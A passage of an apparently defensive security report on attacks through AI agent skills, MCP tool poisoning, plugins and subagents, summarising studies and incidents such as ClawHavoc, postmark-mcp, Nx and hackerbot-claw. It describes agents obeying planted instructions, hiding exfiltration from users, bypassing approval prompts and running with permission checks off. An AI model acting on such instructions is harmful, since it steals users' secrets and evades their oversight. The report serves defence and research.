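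Some skills steal without any separate program. Koi found a weather skill that read OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold passwords and keys, and sent the contents to an outside address. Two skills for a betting market had one harmful command among hundreds of lines of working code. The command ran whenever the user searched for a market, so anyone who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

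### Keeping the user unaware

Liu and colleagues describe a skill for sending email whose instructions told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message, not to ask the user's permission and not to mention it in conversation. Instructions in another skill, which connected agents to Slack, told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. An agent that follows such instructions will leave the theft out of its report to the user, who may read nothing else.

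Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 did something that nobody could have inferred from the public description, most often contacting an undocumented network address. Only 15 contained scrambled code. The skills mostly hid their behavior by not mentioning it, so comparing a skill's description with what it does when it runs is likely to reveal more than searching for suspicious code.

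### How often agents follow harmful instructions

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, measured how often two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, would act on a malicious skill. They chose these agents because both were available to staff at Transurban, a toll-road company that took part in the research. They started with 471 real shell commands of kinds that attackers use. Six language models each wrote a harmless-looking skill around every command, typically presenting the command as a setup step, which gave 2,826 skills.

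Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in 95.5–96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6–74.0%. The gap was widest for commands that send data to an outside address, where Gemini CLI complied in 95.5% of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5%. The results differed little by which model had written the skill.

In most of the failed attacks, the agent overlooked the extra step or mentioned it without running it, so Qwen Code's lower rate doesn't mean that it was good at recognizing danger. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. In about a tenth of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, it declined the step as unrelated to the task, a useful habit that Gemini CLI lacked.

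The rates are approximate because three language models judged whether each attack had succeeded. On Qwen Code's runs, the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a single judge's rate could have been off by more than 20 percentage points. However, the majority verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers. The experiment also tested only two agents, with the skill already installed, so it does not measure how many people encounter such skills.

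### Many skills, few attackers

To find out how many malicious skills were in circulation, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They narrowed these down in stages:

1. They searched the scripts and instruction files for suspicious patterns, with a language model reading the text. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran every candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious.
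3. Two researchers independently examined each of the 762. A skill counted as malicious only if both thought it probably or definitely was.

In total, 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection, were confirmed as malicious. They contained 632 separate harmful elements, of which 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts. These percentages are shares of elements, not of skills or of damage done. Much of the harm was ordinary malware that started from a text file, for example through an instruction to download and run a program. Only 209 of the 632 elements were attempts to manipulate the agent through language or to extract data from its context, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were of other kinds.

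One publisher released 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different well-known brand, but all shared the same 26 lines, which included a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the computer. This publisher's template supplied 58.5% of the harmful elements, so the 84.2% partly reflects the habits of one attacker.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports even greater concentration on ClawHub. The researchers gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had actually published, including deleted ones recovered from the registry's version history. Two of the 50 accounts involved had published 81% of the skills, and 86.3% of the skills contained a fake dependency like ClawHavoc's. The researchers started from published incident reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so their collection probably over-represents large campaigns. But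 SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026) reports similar concentration, with over 575 malicious skills from only 13 developer accounts.

Attacks made purely of language were almost absent from the 703, possibly because they work less reliably. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and ran them with a real agent, 94.5% of those with harmful code passed the test, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on text alone. The second figure overstates the success of text attacks, because a skill also passed if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and refused it. People may also find fewer text attacks, since the published reports come mostly from companies looking for malware.

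### Why one count finds 11.9% and another 0.16%

The 341 malicious skills that Koi found made up 11.9% of ClawHub, about 75 times the share that Liu and colleagues found. Both figures are probably sound, and most of the difference comes from the ClawHavoc campaign. Without that campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the largest publisher in their collection, Liu and colleagues would have found 72 among 98,295, or 0.07%. The remaining difference is about threefold.

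Differences in source and timing could explain the gap. People uploaded skills to ClawHub for users of one popular assistant, while the two catalogues automatically gathered skills from public GitHub repositories, including many that their authors had never promoted. This adds harmless skills to the total and lowers the percentage that are malicious. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) dates the discovery of the ClawHub wave to between 27 January and 1 February.

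Their method was also stricter and might have missed ClawHavoc. They ran each skill on Linux for no more than 60 seconds, whereas the ClawHavoc skills delivered malware for Windows and Macs after a person carried out a manual step. They call their 157 a lower bound for similar reasons. When they re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained code or instructions that did not activate during the test. The researchers don't say how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, and the sample was typical, the total would rise to about 4% of the collection, still well below Koi's figure.

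Other security companies' counts fall between those two or above both. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984. Guo and colleagues cite the Chinese company Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. Claw Times reports that Bitdefender found malware in about 20% of ClawHub's skills.

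| Count | Date | Where | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Harmful behaviour in a trial run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koi | Around 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | Skills judged malicious in a full audit | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February 2026 | Mainly ClawHub | Malicious content confirmed by a person | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
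| Koi, updated | 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | As in Koi's first count | 824 of over 10,700 (under 8%) |
| Bitdefender | March 2026 | ClawHub | Skills said to contain malware | About 20% |
| Antiy | First half of 2026 | ClawHub | Skills in a coordinated campaign | 1,184, with no total given |

Snyk's figure is surprisingly low for a scan so close to Koi's in time and place. Removals may explain part of the gap. To Snyk's knowledge, only eight of the 76 malicious skills it found were still online on 5 February, so ClawHub had evidently begun deleting them, and a slightly later scan would have found fewer. The rest of the gap is hard to investigate because, as Guo and colleagues point out, Snyk has not released the samples behind its count.

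Snyk also reported that 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue and 36.82% had an issue of some kind. Both figures include honest mistakes, and the 13.4% is close to Koi's 11.9% only by coincidence.

Bitdefender's 20% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. A fifth of ClawHub's 48,682 skills in March 2026 would be more than 9,700, many times the number anyone else has reported. The percentage probably refers to an earlier and much smaller version of the registry, or to a broader definition of malware. Antiy's count of 1,184 can't be converted to a percentage without knowing how many skills Antiy examined. VPNCentral gives the same total and attributes 677 of those skills to one attacker, so Antiy's count shows the same concentration as the others.

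The 487 repositories that AIR counted for TrojanPony include 413 forks, which are copies of a repository under another account, and 51 repositories connected with a fake version of the video game GTA VI. The rest were the 20 hijacked repositories and three fake desktop programs. The total therefore measures how widely the malicious files had spread, not how many different skills the attacker made or how many people they infected.

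These percentages don't measure a particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill. If someone picked ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious one would be about 72% on Koi's figure and 1.6% on Liu and colleagues' figure. But people choose skills by name, popularity and search position, all of which attackers try to influence. A careful user who installs only from known authors also faces a much lower risk than a careless one. Even a registry with few malicious skills can do a lot of harm if one of them becomes popular. The number of people who installed each malicious skill would be more useful for estimating risk, but most of the published counts leave it out.

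The percentages also go out of date quickly. When Liu and colleagues looked at the catalogues again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

### Flaws that honest authors leave behind

Li and colleagues studied harm that skill authors did not intend, where an attacker controls only something the agent reads. They searched all of ClawHub for flaws such an attacker could exploit, checked the main results by hand, and tested a sample to see which flaws an attacker could reach.

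Among the 3,128 skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify exactly, 1,555, or 49.6%, used a package version with a publicly known flaw. Most skills on ClawHub declare no dependencies, so this was only 3.2% of the registry. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. On npm, by contrast, researchers usually discover the flaw after a package has started using the vulnerable version.

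Attackers could exploit few of these flaws. Often the skill never loaded the vulnerable package, or loaded it without using the faulty part. The researchers confirmed that input from the agent could reach the flaw in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. Most of the flaws in those 47 were of limited use to an attacker. Three known flaws accounted for 28 of the 47 skills, and one of them mattered only if the user kept passwords in a particular file.

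Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer and more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills, about 0.6% of the registry, in which text supplied by the agent could end up running as a command. In a sandbox, they managed to exploit 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skills' own code, but none of the 14 they tried in dependencies. They chose the cases to cover different kinds of flaw and fed the harmful input straight to the skill, so the tests didn't measure how often an agent would pass on an attacker's text.

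They tested this with a live agent and 200 skills that their scanner had flagged. The agent ran the planted command in 97 cases (48.5%). In 95 of these, it had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, where the command ran before the skill started, as in the travel example at the beginning of this report. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no such flaw in their own code. The researchers then repeated the 97 cases with a tool that passes text to a program without interpreting it as a command. The attack worked in only 10 cases (5.0% of the original 200), all involving skills with a confirmed flaw.

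The agent in this test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In an earlier trial, the larger GPT-4o refused text that was recognizably code, and newer models may refuse more. The 48.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how today's agents behave. The comparison between the two ways of running a command is more likely to hold, because it depends on how the client handles text and much less on the model's judgement.

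### What to fix first

These results suggest that client makers can remove the largest risk from careless skills. Passing input to skills as plain text would have stopped most of the successful attacks without changing any skill. Asking authors to repair their code would be slower and would not help the 56 skills that had no flaw to repair.

Li and colleagues recommend that registries rank flaws in a skill's own code above warnings about its dependencies. Otherwise a security team could spend most of its time on the 1,508 skills whose vulnerable packages an attacker can't reach through the agent. Dependency checks are still worth running when a skill is published, because a corrected version was already available for 98.6% of the flaws that were public by then, and skill authors rarely fix them later. After six months, 88.7% of the known flaws remained, and authors had upgraded or removed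 the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although more than half of the affected skills had received some update.

Neither measure would have done much against ClawHavoc or TrojanPony. The ClawHavoc skills did not rely on a flaw in a package, because the attackers asked for the malware to be installed. A client that passes text safely will still run a malicious command as the skill's author wrote it. Defending against malicious skills requires checking who published a skill and what it does when it runs.

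Limiting what a skill can reach would help against both malicious and careless skills. Li and colleagues examined 264 of the skills with a confirmed flaw in their own code and found that 46% both read a password or key and used the network. In those skills, one injected command could be enough to send the password or key to an attacker. A client that gave each skill only the files and network addresses it needed would make that theft harder. These limits would give less protection against a skill that persuades the user to install a separate program outside the agent, as ClawHavoc did.

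## Compromise through subagents, plugins and MCP servers

A malicious skill puts its instructions into the main agent's context, and a user can read them in SKILL.md. Attacks through subagents, plugins and MCP servers are harder to see, because a subagent's instructions stay in a separate context, a plugin installs several components at once, and an MCP server may run on a third party's computer.

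### Subagents

In Claude Code, a text file defines each subagent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the file needs only a name and a description, but can also set which tools the subagent may use and which model it runs on. The rest of the file holds the subagent's standing instructions. A subagent whose tools include the one that starts agents can start its own subagents, up to a depth limit.

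Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon installs a stranger's definition for a subagent that finds hotels. The stranger could include an instruction to recommend one booking site regardless of price, or to send it the traveller's details. The main agent would receive a summary containing a hotel and a plausible reason for choosing it, but not the stranger's instruction.

A subagent definition can also name the model that the subagent runs on. This overrides the user's default unless the main agent picks a model for the task or the user has forced one model on every subagent through a separate setting. Models differ widely in how well they resist planted instructions, so an attacker could name one that is easier to fool. Claude Code ignores four fields when a definition comes in a plugin, so a definition file that the user copies in by hand can set more fields than one in a plugin.

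The main agent has little reason to check a subagent's report. To verify the hotel recommendation, it would have to open the same web pages, which would fill the context that delegation was meant to keep short.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested how a main agent responds to a subagent's bad report when evidence against it is available. They built 1,890 tasks in which the main agent could consult up to four subagents. One subagent had a private, risky goal, much as a subagent with a poisoned definition would, and the other three worked for the user. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of model and client. When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the main agent still followed that advice, or let the risky subagent do the work, in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48% to 100% across systems.

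The 72.0% applies only to cases in which a contradiction came up. A risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 runs (2.7%), and risky advice determined what the system did in 3,381 (12.2%). Even when the main agent had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Clients may label each subagent with the model it uses and whether that model belongs to the same family as the main agent's. These labels had a large effect on which subagents the main agent trusted. Swapping the family labels made the main agent obtain the risky response nearly three times as often. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and a subagent with a false family label ran a poisoned cleaning skill that deleted every cache folder. Another subagent checked the work only after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.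 Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

A compromised subagent can also try to widen its role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 188 tasks, using a main agent with nine subagents for jobs such as payments, messages and web searches. A malicious subagent sent manipulative messages during one task within its role, and the researchers then checked whether the main agent involved it in unrelated tasks. The attacking model was the same throughout. Messages from the malicious subagent alone succeeded on 32% of unrelated tasks when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the main agent and on 73% when GPT-5.6-Sol was. The highest rate for GPT-5.6-Sol in any setting was 93%.

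When every agent used GPT-5.6-Sol, an unsupported claim to a new role worked 83% of the time. The same claim worked only 1% of the time when every agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but adding forged records of earlier work raised that to 53%. Users would have had trouble noticing, because most tasks still succeeded. In the comparison with one attacking model, these messages lowered the completion rate by 11 percentage points with GPT-5.6-Sol and by two to four points with the other five models.

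Limiting each subagent's tools doesn't fully prevent this. The subagents in the experiment had fixed lists of tools, so a payment subagent couldn't send a message itself. But once the main agent let it coordinate the job, it could pass the message to the subagent that could send it, and read the contents in the process. Warnings in the prompt and restrictions on communication didn't consistently reduce the risk either.

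### Plugins

A single approval could let a travel plugin install a skill, a hook, the address of an MCP server and a script that looks up fares. The model may decline to follow the skill, but the client runs hooks without involving the model, and Red Hat points out that scripts also run without it. A model's ability to recognize malicious instructions therefore gives no protection against a malicious hook.

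Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor that combined a malicious plugin hook with a prompt injection. The hook bypassed the prompt that asks a person to approve an action, and the injection then made Claude Code send out the user's files. The user had approved the plugin but had not agreed to skip later approvals.

A compromised plugin repository can also affect people who never install the plugin. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs such as tests and releases. If a job uses an action from the plugin's repository and refers to it by branch name, each run executes whatever is currently on that branch. These jobs often have access to passwords for publishing software or managing cloud servers, so one bad change to the branch could compromise other projects' releases.

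A legitimate plugin can also pass on an attacker's instructions. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the user's project folder and fed their contents to the model through the trusted channel for hooks. An attacker only had to put a rule file in a repository and wait for a Hookify user to open it. Pluto Security, a security vendor, tried five sets of instructions that looked like ordinary project conventions. All five made Claude Opus 4.6 reveal secrets from the user's computer, and the model flagged none of them. The only source for this result is the vendor's own very small test.

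Anthropic closed Pluto's report because it considered the behaviour intended. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, and in Anthropic's view a user who agrees also trusts the instructions inside. This rule is clear, and a coding agent needs to read project files to be useful. But someone who trusts a folder enough to edit its code may not realize that a plugin will turn a file in that folder into instructions for the agent. Users approve the folder and the plugin separately, without being told what the two will do together.

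### Tool descriptions that work as instructions

When a client connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. The client puts this list into the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025.

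A poisoned tool can compromise an agent without ever running. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supposed security tool whose description contains an instruction to read the user's private key before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with an ordinary file tool from a legitimate server. The list of tools the agent used would therefore contain only legitimate ones.

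Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 such test cases around 45 real servers and ran them on 20 model configurations. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average and in 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini. No model refused more than 3% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attributed to these models following instructions better. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the harmful action, whether or not the action would have worked.

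*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes a larger experiment, from July 2026, that ran the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli, both of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, connected agents to one honest and one malicious server and planted a secret in a shared folder. They tested 45 attacks across 18 models and 12 setups. Eleven of the setups used a framework, which is ready-made code for connecting a model to its tools. The agent took a harmful action in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict.

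| Model | Share of runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Anthropic models were far more resistant than the previous generation, so Wang and colleagues' finding that weaker models were more resistant no longer holds in general. But newer models were not always safer, as the two large Mistral models show. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the prompt injection and still carried it out.

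The overall 22.9% combines outcomes that differ in seriousness. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. Most of the remaining cases were calls to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker's server would have received whatever the agent put in the call, so 2.8% is probably too low an estimate of actual theft.

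None of the frameworks checked descriptions for planted instructions. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 setups, and the exceptions had mechanical causes. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI (16.6%), for example, because some attacks relied on two tools having the same name, which it rejects. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all of them.

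A simple text filter built by Shaikh and Montaruli rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, but it also rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). At that rate, a registry with 70,000 harmless tool descriptions would get about 5,000 false alarms.

### What searches of public servers have found

These experiments measure what happens once a poisoned server is connected, but not how many such servers exist. Several studies have searched public collections for poisoned servers and honest mistakes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covered six registries. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned source code for the servers in the official MCP registry, and *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for flaws in server code. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher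 Padilla sent test requests to live servers.

| Study | Servers | Suspected tool poisoning | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 67,057 collected, with a subset scanned | 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions | 833 with exploitable flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 with source code | None | About 7.6% with a serious weakness, after correcting for false alarms |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | Not counted | 27,123 automatic reports; 124 of 150 checked by hand were real |
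| Padilla | 414 live servers | 47 flagged | 68 reportable flaws |

Kraishan's zero and Padilla's 47 are compatible because the two counted different things. Kraishan searched tool descriptions for obvious instructions to the model. Padilla's category also includes servers whose tool list changed during a session, or that repeated a planted tool definition in a response. Either can happen without malicious intent. Kraishan's search also covered less than the figure of 14,353 suggests, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. Even with none found in those, the true share could be as high as about 0.09%, and the search would have missed disguised instructions.

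Obvious tool poisoning therefore seems rare in public registries, while ordinary security mistakes are common. In Kraishan's census, the most frequent serious weakness was accepting connections too freely, which affected about 6.8% of servers after correction. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the live servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. Some of these relied on other keys, so not all of them were open to anyone. Padilla counted the servers that offered tools without requiring any credentials in only one scan, and found 106 of 464 (23%).

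*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 publicly registered flaws related to MCP as of February 2026. Most were of high or critical severity. They typically let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the intended folder, and they affected clients and software development kits as well as servers.

Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. The second tool checks the text of the command, not the contents of any file the command opens, so an attacker can evade the block by getting the agent to use both tools in turn. Because neither tool calls the other, a reviewer who examined each separately would miss the connection. Such combinations made up 31% of the automatic reports, and the researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 they checked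 by hand.

### Servers that change after approval

The operator of a remote MCP server can alter its tools without changing anything on the user's machine. The official registry would not show the change, because it doesn't record tool definitions. It does record each server's general description, code packages and web address, which Kraishan compared across versions.

Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify installed clients of them, and the registry data can't be used to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry, since most servers had published only one version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) similarly found that about three-quarters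 of the registry's entries never changed over 89 days.

Tools change more often than their registry entries suggest. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and late versions of a set of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. A user who approved a server based on its tools may soon be relying on different ones. If users had to approve every change, they would get many requests about harmless updates and might stop reading them.

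Servers also disappear quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one scan, and 193 of them no longer responded three days later. Abandoned servers can be dangerous because registries still list them. Li and Gao found that an attacker could sometimes claim the deleted account or address behind a listing and put a malicious server there. They also found that owners had left access tokens in public setup examples, which would let an attacker change a legitimate server. In other cases the publisher is the attacker, as with the email server postmark-mcp in 2025.

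### Attacks that use an agent already on the machine

An attacker can sometimes use an agent without getting a component into it, because other compromised software can start an agent the user already has and give it instructions.

In July 2025 an attacker put a malicious prompt into the official VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with the prompt in it, but later said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

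A month later, attackers stole publishing access to Nx, a popular set of npm packages for building software, and released malicious versions. The installation script looked for passwords and keys, and for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found an agent, it started it with the permission checks turned off and told it to search the computer for valuable files. The script then uploaded the results to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The script already had the user's access and could have searched without an agent, but with one, the attackers didn't have to anticipate where each user kept such files.

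In February 2026 an attacker used an AI model to carry out the break-ins as well. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked six open-source projects within 37 hours. The times and counts for this campaign come only from *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis by the security vendor Pillar Security. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and general methods and a language model wrote and submitted the attacks, although the account described itself as an autonomous agent.

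The worst damage was to Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for known flaws. One of Trivy's automated jobs ran code from strangers' proposed changes with access to Aqua's credentials, despite a comment in the job's file that such code never ran. The attacker stole a token that worked across Aqua's whole organization. In under 45 minutes, the attacker deleted 97 releases, including the checksums users could have verified their copies with, and published a malicious VS Code extension under Aqua's name.

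Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background without permission checks. Its prompt of about 2,000 words presented the theft of keys and passwords as a legally required investigation. A second version told the agent to save its findings in a new repository under the developer's GitHub account, which would look like normal use to anyone monitoring the network. Cohen found no public repositories of this kind, so it is unclear whether the second version stole anything.

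About 90 minutes after the attack on Trivy, the attacker targeted the ambient-code project, which used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, the file Claude Code reads for project instructions, with orders to deface the project's front page and post a fake approval. Claude Code recognized the injection within 82 seconds, refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried a milder version disguised as a consistency policy, and Claude Code refused that too. According to Cohen, this was the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress.

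Other tests show that such refusals are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 followed all five Hookify instructions, which also came from a file in the project folder. They looked like routine conventions, whereas the hackerbot-claw instructions were for obvious vandalism. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee showed that a single GitHub issue, a public comment that anyone can post, could take over coding agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the attack on Claude Code let Novee run its own code and steal credentials. All three companies have since made changes.

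Novee blamed the software around the models more than the models' judgement. In OpenAI's case, one stage of an automated job could write to an instruction file that later stages followed, so a single injection could affect all of them. OpenAI separated the stages and now documents the file as untrusted input. Even when the model fails to recognize an attack, an agent that handles comments from strangers can do less harm if it has no publishing credentials and can't change the next stage's instructions.

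## Components that behave well first and turn harmful later

Users who can't inspect a component often judge it by its history. A travel skill that has booked trips for a year without trouble seems safer than one that appeared yesterday. Attackers can exploit this habit by giving a component a good history before it does any harm.

A component that behaves well at first can turn harmful in four ways. A hostile author can publish harmless versions before a harmful one. An attacker can take control of an honest author's component, along with its reputation. Someone can change a web page that an agent reads when following a skill's instructions, without changing the skill itself. A contributor can do honest work on another person's project until the owner lets them publish releases, then publish a harmful one, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.

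### Authors who were hostile from the start

In September 2025 a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the first fifteen versions worked properly. The next version, 1.0.16, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Each email still reached its recipient, so neither the agent nor the user had any reason to suspect a problem.

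The publisher seemed credible. According to Koi, he was a software engineer who used his real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. He had also copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server and used its name. Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm, so anyone who looked there for the official version would have found the imitation.

The postmark-mcp package had fifteen clean versions before it turned harmful, but they covered only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. A publisher can also release many versions in an afternoon, so the number of clean versions means little without their dates.

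Koi did not determine whether the developer planned the theft or gave in to money troubles or an offer. The short interval and the use of another company's name suggest a plan. The number of victims is also uncertain. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were affected, assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. But the one-fifth share was a guess, and one person may have downloaded several versions.

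A larger campaign followed in July 2026 on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account whose first public activity was on 2 July. That day the attacker set up a GitHub organization with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including several useful skills.

By 5 July skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals, and one already had 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys.

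The main instruction files still described ordinary tasks. They sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing, and some skills sent it to another skill first. A user could therefore read a skill's entire SKILL.md without seeing the harmful command. Honest authors also split long instructions into several files to keep the agent's context short.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported that the attackers had "waited for the downloads to pile up", but by Zenity Labs' dates they waited only six days. On 11 July the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the copies, and by 2 August the whole group had passed 1.7 million. Even at 46,600 installs a day for the seven days from 5 to 11 July, the copies would have had about 326,000, less than a fifth of the 2 August total. Most of the installs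 therefore came after the skills had turned harmful. The clean week probably mattered because it got the skills into the rankings, where more people could find them.

The 1.7 million figure is the total number of installs across related skills, several of which had nearly 300,000 each, so anyone who installed more than one is counted more than once. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected.

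The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Security researchers reported one within two hours and the other within one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful, until Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August. A few weeks without a complaint on skills.sh was evidently weaker evidence of safety than a day without one on PyPI, where more people and programs were looking for malware.

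Zenity (2026) also reported a malicious skill that gained more than 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it, so its clean record until then showed only that nobody had noticed the harm. The company also found hundreds of empty package names reserved for later use. Reserving a name costs almost nothing, and a package published under it a year later may look well established.

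### Components that change hands

When a component changes hands, it usually keeps its name, stars and install count. The TrojanPony operator exploited this by using a stolen access token to add malware to a real developer's repositories. Attackers can sometimes gain control of a component without stealing anything.

An attacker can take over a skill by claiming an abandoned account name, as with the MCP servers in the previous section. When a GitHub user renames an account, others can claim the old username, but a registry may still point to it. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a study that found 121 skills exposed this way through seven repositories. The most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads.

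The security company AIR reported a much larger number in its SkillJacking study. According to the summary in AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents, or about 145 per skill. People were already using these skills, so an attacker would not have needed to advertise them or wait for installs. The 134,000 is AIR's own count and presumably refers to agents that depended on the repositories, not agents that lost data. AIR may have found more skills than the other study because it searched a different collection or included other ways of taking over a repository.

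A user who checks the history of a skill that has changed hands will find an accurate record of years of good releases, but the person who made them no longer controls the next one. Warning users about every change of control would help, though the warnings would also cover the many honest maintainers who rename an account, retire or pass a project to a friend.

### Skills whose linked pages change

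AIR's fake skill of June 2026, brand-landingpage, turned harmful without any change to its text. It gained credibility from a marketplace repository's 36,000 stars and was presented as a way to build a brand's web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Its instructions to the agent were to follow Stitch's online documentation, install the software if it was missing and leave out the technical details when talking to the user.

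Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that an honest author could have written every one of these instructions for new software that changes often. The only thing wrong was the address of the documentation, which belonged to AIR instead of Google. Someone who didn't know the real address could have read the whole file carefully and found nothing suspicious.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the address first led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. The skill's hash would have been the same before and after the change.

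The Hacker News cautions that the figure of 26,000 agents comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace and promoted it in the same article. The account of the method is better supported. Hoppe traced the skill through GitHub's public records and found the file still in the marketplace repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

An honest author's skill can become dangerous in the same way. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found scams at web addresses that programmers had used as placeholders in examples. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The sites showed the scams to only some visitors, so a reviewer who opened the link might have seen a harmless page. An agent may never visit an address that appears only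 in an example, so many of the 349 skills were probably not dangerous.

### AI-run accounts that build a record

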